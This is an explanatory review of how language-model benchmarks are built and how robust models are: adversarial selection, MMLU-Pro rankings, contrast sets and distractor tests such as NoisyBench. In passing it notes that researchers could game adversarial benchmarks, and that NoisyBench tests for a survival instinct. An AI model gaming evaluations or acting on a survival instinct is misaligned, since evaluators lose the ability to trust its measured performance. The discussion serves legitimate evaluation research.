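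Selection could also put models that had not voted at a disadvantage. Li compared eight-model panels with four members from one line to panels with only one. The line's other models, which were on neither panel, scored 0.66 points worse on the tasks selected by the first kind of panel, relative to similar models from other lines. The effect is small, but Li detected it in six of the seven lines tested.

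### The order of models on MMLU-Pro's questions

These experiments used random panels, but benchmark designers choose theirs. MMLU-Pro is a real example of a chosen panel, though an imperfect one, because its designers removed more questions in a later review and the published data don't show which step removed which question. Li therefore compared results on all the original MMLU questions with those on the 6,580 that MMLU-Pro kept.

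Five of the eight panel models had stored results. On the kept questions, these five scored 1.68 points lower than expected from other systems with similar overall accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 5.36 points lower than expected, while Yi-6B, also on the panel, scored 1.06 points higher. Llama 2 models accounted for four of the eight votes.

Li then compared how pairs of systems ranked on the full set of questions and on the kept ones. Among the five panel models and 70 systems not derived from them, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order. When the same number of questions per subject was selected at random, usually between 16 and 39 pairs did.

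Most of these changes involved systems that were nearly guessing. The 31 unrelated systems that scored below 40% on the full set of questions scored between 24% and 27% on the kept ones, where guessing gives 25%. Among systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random selections. Li chose the 30% limit after seeing the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

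However, when Li added 79 systems derived from the panel models, 36 pairs reversed order by more than chance could explain. In every one, the system that lost its lead was descended from the 7-billion or 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Differences in subject, estimated difficulty and position of the correct answer did not explain the pattern. Of 770 pairs containing a descendant of the smaller Llama 2 and an unrelated system, 315 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 in random selections matched on those three properties.

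Both of Phang and colleagues' explanations therefore seem to apply. Noise in scores near the guessing level accounts for much of the change in rankings, and the models most closely related to the panel also fall relative to the others. The later review may have contributed to either effect. Neither effect is inevitable, since on BigCodeBench's harder version the number of pairs of models that changed order was within the range for random selections.

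Li recommends that designers publish which models are on a panel, which line each model belongs to, and how each one answered every question. Researchers could then report scores for panel members and other models from the same lines separately from the rest.

### What the selection leaves out

A test could be equally hard for every model and still measure the wrong thing. Bowman and Dahl object that adversarial selection can remove questions that test skills a task requires, because the adversary already has those skills. If the adversary handles negation well, few questions about negation remain, so a later model that handles negation badly loses almost no points.

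Kaushik and colleagues' randomized experiment gives some evidence of such gaps, since few of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when". A test made from those questions would rarely check whether a model can find dates, a skill readers often need.

Bowman and Dahl also argue that models score higher on these tests for being different from the adversary. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, and only 20 of these questions are the same. Both score 90%. On a test made from the first model's 100 errors, the first scores 0% and the second 80%. The second model's other 80 errors don't lower its score because those questions aren't in the test. Researchers could exploit this by not pretraining a new model on the adversary's data, so that the two make different mistakes.

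A filter can also remove a shortcut for one model but leave it available to another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice questions about law. Its designers filtered the set until Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 20.4% correctly when shown only the answer options. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% right under the same condition. If researchers compared the two models on the complete questions, part of any lead for GPT-5.6 could come from clues in the options.

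Bowman and Dahl see a use for adversarial competitions, which measure, for each of several systems, how hard it is to write valid questions that the system answers incorrectly. Each system is therefore tested on questions aimed at its own weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl would hold such competitions periodically and use an ordinary test for routine comparisons.

### When ordinary tests stop separating models

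The case for adversarial selection is that ordinary tests have become too easy to distinguish strong models, as Kiela and colleagues argued when they proposed Dynabench. For example, Phang and colleagues' six best models all scored between 89.6% and 90.8% on the full MultiNLI test.

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, measured how well 29 datasets could separate models. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it describes how well each exam question distinguishes stronger students from weaker ones. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

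p(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the question's difficulty, γ is the chance of guessing correctly, and α, called discrimination, sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. Suppose γ is 0.25 and α is 2, and compare two models with abilities of 1 and 2. On a question of difficulty 1, their chances of answering correctly are 62.5% and 91%, so their answers help to tell them apart. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard are almost no help, because both models are almost certain to be right at difficulty −3, and both have about a 25% chance, the same as guessing, at difficulty 5.

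Vania and colleagues estimated these values from the answers of 18 pretrained models, including copies saved partway through training. They calculated how steep each question's curve was at the best model's ability, since a steep curve there means the question could distinguish that model from a slightly better one. SNLI and MultiNLI were among the worst datasets by this measure. The best three were HellaSwag; MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time; and Quoref, which asks what the expressions in a passage refer to.

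This supports adversarial selection to some extent, because models were used to exclude easy questions from both HellaSwag and Quoref. But WinoGrande, which was filtered with AFLite, was hard for all the models and not among the best at separating them. Vania and colleagues conclude that a dataset with many hard questions doesn't always distinguish strong models from weak ones. They also did not check whether the datasets test the intended skills, so a question that separates models because some of them use a shortcut would score as well on their measure as one that does test them.

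A test can be hard enough to separate models without adversarial selection. Phang and colleagues chose Cosmos QA partly because its designers had not selected questions adversarially. The six models that were nearly tied on MultiNLI scored from 74.4% to 87.6% on Cosmos QA.

Bowman and Dahl propose making ordinary tests harder, larger or both. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. But the second gain is a tenth the size, so detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as many questions. They estimate that an inference test with 500,000 examples and ten labels for each would cost more than $1 million, even under optimistic assumptions.

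Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that large language models exceed average human accuracy on so many benchmarks that some researchers worry about running out of hard ones. Many benchmarks can still distinguish between at least some models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 56 benchmarks and excluded only four because they left too little room to distinguish between the models in the study. Four others failed a second check for rankings that depended on following an answer format instead of on ability.

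### Changing the questions without asking a model

Bowman and Dahl mention contrast sets as a promising way to improve an ordinary test. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed that the people who build a dataset should also make small changes to some of its test items that usually alter the correct answer. Each original item and its altered versions form a contrast set.

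For example, one passage in MC-TACO describes a man as "a dissolute alcoholic", and the question is how often he drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer. In the altered version he "keeps very healthy habits", which makes the same answer unlikely. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences are instead meant to change the model's answer while leaving the correct answer the same.

The changes are small so that any misleading cue in the original stays in place while the answer changes. A model that relies on the cue gives the same answer to both versions and gets one wrong. Gardner and colleagues therefore report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right.

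They advise against consulting a model while writing the changes, because even seeing its answers can lead the writer to target its particular weaknesses. They accept trying a few early examples on a model to learn which kinds of change are worth the effort. They also prefer to have the dataset's designers write the changes instead of crowdworkers, because the designers know which skills the test is meant to measure. Most changes took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

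The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one strong model on each. The table shows seven of the ten. Scores are in percent, but the datasets use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The contrast sets also differ in size, so consistency is harder to achieve on some datasets than on others.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original test | Model, altered items | Consistency | People, original test | People, altered items |
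|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Quoref | What an expression refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
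| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – | – |

All seven models lost points, although nobody had chosen the changes because they fooled a model. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, each answering questions that someone else had altered. They lost far less than the models on IMDb, PERSPECTRUM and ROPES. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so those altered questions were probably harder for both.

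The experts also recorded the kind of change they made, which helps locate a weakness. DROP's original questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage, so a model can do well without working out when anything happened. The model's F1 was 47.3 when the experts rearranged the events and 67.5 when they added more reasoning steps.

No model helps select the examples in a contrast set, so no model is penalized for its own part in the selection, but the experts' choices can be one-sided too. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts tend to write about problems that researchers already know well, so they recommend adding expert-written examples to a broad crowdsourced test, not replacing the test with them. Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets made long after a dataset's release, as most of theirs were, may reflect what people have learned about existing models. They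 also tested only one model per dataset, so their results do not show whether contrast sets would rank models differently from the original tests.

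## NoisyBench: distracting text and current language models

In the earlier experiments, researchers fine-tuned most of the models on a known dataset, such as SQuAD or MultiNLI, and could therefore compare the test questions with the training questions. They usually can't do this with a large language model, because its developers train it on much of the public web and on other data that they rarely publish, and users then prompt it without further training.

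Calling a test out-of-distribution for such a model is therefore a conjecture. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, argues that training on such open-ended data leaves no clear boundary between data inside and outside the training distribution. The training data may even include public test questions with their answers.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, found signs of this in GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was higher than the typical score on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Some models may well have trained on the original problems. The original numbers might instead be slightly easier, but that would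 help every model, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored almost as well on the new versions, while Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 dropped more.

Developers also add distractors to training data. A report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which irrelevant documents lowered scores by 30–40% relative to the same questions without documents. After the developers trained the model on questions accompanied by irrelevant text, the drop was 10%. A reader who saw only the second result could mistake the effect of practice with distractors for a more general improvement in reading.

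### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied Jia and Liang's idea to prompted models by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's current age. The added sentence, that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, doesn't change the answer of 24.

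The researchers tested Codex and GPT-3.5 with several kinds of prompt. At most 18% of the problems that a model solved without an added sentence were still solved with every type of irrelevant sentence. This measure is strict, because a model that got each of 40 versions right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right 13% of the time. Accuracy depended on how many words the added sentence shared with the problem, but hardly on the size of the number in that sentence. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did giving it a solved example that contained irrelevant information.

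Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the calculation, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suggest that the models had trained on problems containing only the necessary information. If so, this is a gap in the training data like those Liu and colleagues found by inoculation, but here nobody compared the training data with the test. Solved examples with similar clauses did not prevent the errors.

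*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of such clauses' meaning from that of their length. Misleading clauses lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Neutral filler of the same length, containing the same number, lowered it by 5 to 7 points. Filler without a number had no detectable effect, so extra length alone evidently did little to reduce accuracy.

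### Eleven datasets with added text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduced NoisyBench, which extends the approach to much longer distractors and many more tasks. It has 2,766 questions from eleven datasets. Three datasets require finding answers in retrieved documents, and three test logic, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Three more test for social bias and for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct, and the last two simulate customer-service work for a shop and an airline.

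Each model answers every question under four conditions:

- The clean condition has no added text.
- The second condition adds random documents.
- The third adds random conversations between users and a chatbot.
- The fourth adds a hard distractor, which is related to the question but should not help to answer it. The retrieval datasets already came with misleading passages. For the reasoning and alignment datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the distractors.

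The added text comes before the question. It is usually longer than 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on every dataset except the mathematics one.

Lee and colleagues summarize the results with harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight. The table gives ordinary averages of their eleven scores and shows the loss under hard distractors for both kinds of average.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractors | Loss, ordinary average | Loss, harmonic mean |
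|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 29% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 26% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 36% | 41% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 | 36% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 45% | 81% |

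The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the model in the last row. Its score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which alone pulled the harmonic mean down sharply. The model's ordinary average fell less, but still by 45%.

The drop in scores also varied widely between datasets and between models. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where a model has to combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the mathematics problems. On MultihopRAG, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores in the clean condition but lowered them in the other three conditions.

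### Longer reasoning

All seven models write out their reasoning before they answer. The more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the reasoning became and the lower the accuracy. Lee and colleagues also generated five answers to each question and compared the shorter with the longer. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and model in this experiment.

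This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the errors. A model that has already taken a wrong turn may write more because of it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, changed the amount of reasoning directly. They put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question and measured the change in accuracy on question i, written Δᵢ, over repeated attempts. Their measure of instability ignores the direction of the change:

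Instability = (1 / N) · Σ |Δᵢ|, for i = 1, …, N

Suppose the added text raises accuracy on one question from 40% to 60% and lowers it on another from 80% to 60%. The average stays at 60%, but the instability is 20 points. The researchers also subtract the instability that chance alone would produce.

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost only 2.1 points on average, but its instability was 4.6 points, and it lost 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. A little reasoning sharply reduced the instability, though more reasoning did not always reduce it further. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Reasoning therefore helped against meaningless text, which offers nothing to reason about, but it could still do harm when the added text contains plausible but useless ideas.

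The questions that changed for one model were unrelated to those that changed for another, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro. By contrast, the AddSent sentences that Jia and Liang selected against one model also worked well against others.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three of the models. Better prompts and automatic methods for improving them brought little reliable benefit. Fine-tuning on correct answers made the two Qwen models worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones, worked better.

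Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), the training method proposed with NoisyBench, adds a second reward to the one for a correct final answer. The training prompts can contain both a distractor and a useful hint, and the model marks the text it relies on. If a second model judges that the marked text matches the hint, the first model receives the extra reward. The extra reward distinguishes answers based on the right information from lucky guesses.

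The next table gives ordinary averages over the eleven datasets with hard distractors.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer only | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

RARE scored highest for all three models, but only two to three points above the ordinary reward. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 2.4 points from the whole procedure. The paper's largest reported gain for a Qwen model, 55% with random documents, appears to be a calculation error. The paper gives a harmonic mean of 55.5 after training, but the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.7, which is a gain of 25%.

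The baselines are uncertain too. With hard distractors, the untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 28.0 on MultihopRAG in the main results but 61.0 in the training experiment, and Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The training questions came from other sources, but the same procedure produced the hard distractors for training and testing. The trained models may therefore have learned features of that procedure, as BiDAF did with AddSent. They also improved on clean questions, so part of the gain is probably unrelated to distractors.

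### Irrelevant rules in a logic puzzle

In November 2026, a more tightly controlled test produced much smaller losses. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models a chain of four rules, such as "If X₀ then X₁", with random strings as names. They told the models that the first item was true and asked whether the last one was. They mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules about other names and ran 20 puzzles at each level. They stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95%.

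Nine models stayed at 95% or above with all 128 irrelevant rules. Five fell below 95% only at 128 rules, and all five still scored at least 80%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 90% with 32 rules, only two errors in 20 puzzles. The clear exception was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which fell to 65% with 64 rules. That figure is imprecise, because 13 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 43% to 82%.

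The correct answer to every puzzle in this part of the test was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100%. This is a concern for the instruction-tuned models, which are meant to answer briefly. In another part of the test, the researchers added a statement that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models almost never answered "Indeterminate" and usually answered "True". Their high scores with irrelevant rules may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "True". The researchers could have measured this effect by using equal numbers of true and false conclusions.

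### Related documents in a long prompt

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested a situation closer to everyday use, in which a search returns the right document along with others on the same subject. They took 270 questions about long documents and added either two or four related documents that did not contain the answer or, for comparison, random documents of similar length. The table gives accuracy in percent.

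| Model | Right document only | Two related | Two random | Four related | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score more than random ones did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016 when Luo and colleagues combined the two sizes). The other two models showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of document. No model lost more than about six points, even though adding four documents more than tripled the length of the typical prompt.

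### Why the results differ

Differences in the added text help reconcile these results. The irrelevant logic rules resemble the relevant ones but use different names, so a model can find the right rules by matching strings. The distractors in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) are harder to rule out because each one offers a plausible alternative answer. GPT-4o found the right value every time among 100 distractors but only 80% of the time among 300 to 1,000. Its wrong answers were values from the distractors, much as most of the models' wrong answers in Jia and Liang's experiment came from the added sentence.

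Text that resembles the question does not always hurt a model's answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested five older models with at most 8 billion parameters, measuring how a sentence placed before "The capital of Germany is" changes the model's raw score for the word "Berlin". If that score falls by 2.3, the odds of "Berlin" against a word whose score is unchanged drop to about a tenth of what they were.

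| Text before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France closely resembles the question, yet it raised the score for "Berlin", apparently because it shows what kind of answer to give. It may also have raised the score for "Paris", but the table does not show this. The sentences about computers did more harm, although they are unrelated to the question.

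The related documents in MUDDLE are real reports, papers and manuals written for other purposes. For the reasoning and alignment questions in NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues told Gemini to write a long text that would make the problem harder. This difference in purpose may also help explain why NoisyBench's losses are so much larger.

The models also differ. In NoisyBench, adding random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 84.4 to 72.0. In the experiment with made-up words, GPT-5.5's score on the same dataset rose by 0.6 points. But the added text and the amount of reasoning differed as well, so we can't conclude from this comparison that newer models are more robust. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

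### Whether the correct answer stays the same

Jia and Liang's validity condition, that the added text must not change the correct answer, applies to all of these tests. Logic puzzles meet it by design, without individual checks, because in ordinary logic extra rules can never cancel a conclusion that already follows.

Distracting text in ordinary language needs more careful checking. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their sentences left the solutions unchanged. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of Bengali mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 checked each altered problem before a native speaker with mathematical training reviewed it. Luo and colleagues also used both automatic and human checks, and their reviewers flagged 42 of 274 items for repair because of problems such as leaked answers and duplicate distractors.

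Lee and colleagues used a language model for this step in NoisyBench and report no human check. The model rejected only 2.7% of the examples. Its instructions also seem to belong to a different task, since they describe the distractor as an "incorrect option" and have the model judge whether it is the same type of thing as the correct answer. That suits a wrong choice in a multiple-choice question, but the model had to check long documents.

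Many questions in BBQ, the social-bias dataset, deliberately give too little information about two people, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A distractor that adds details that seem to be about those people may make another answer reasonable. With hard distractors, DeepSeek-R1's score on BBQ fell from 93.0 to 33.7. Lee and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that even random text can cause misaligned behavior, but the score with random documents was 87.0. Without a human check, it is unclear how much of the drop with hard distractors reflects bias and how much reflects altered questions.

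Jia and Liang also measured how well people answered the altered questions, but neither NoisyBench nor MUDDLE reports human scores with the added text. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. A person who had to read 12,000 tokens of misleading text before each question would probably make more mistakes too.

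Some tests of retrieved text deliberately break the validity condition. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) add documents that contradict the right one, such as a document that names Taipei 101 instead of the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building. They want the system to detect the conflict and decline to answer. A model that still answers "Burj Khalifa" fails their test but would pass one built on Jia and Liang's rules.
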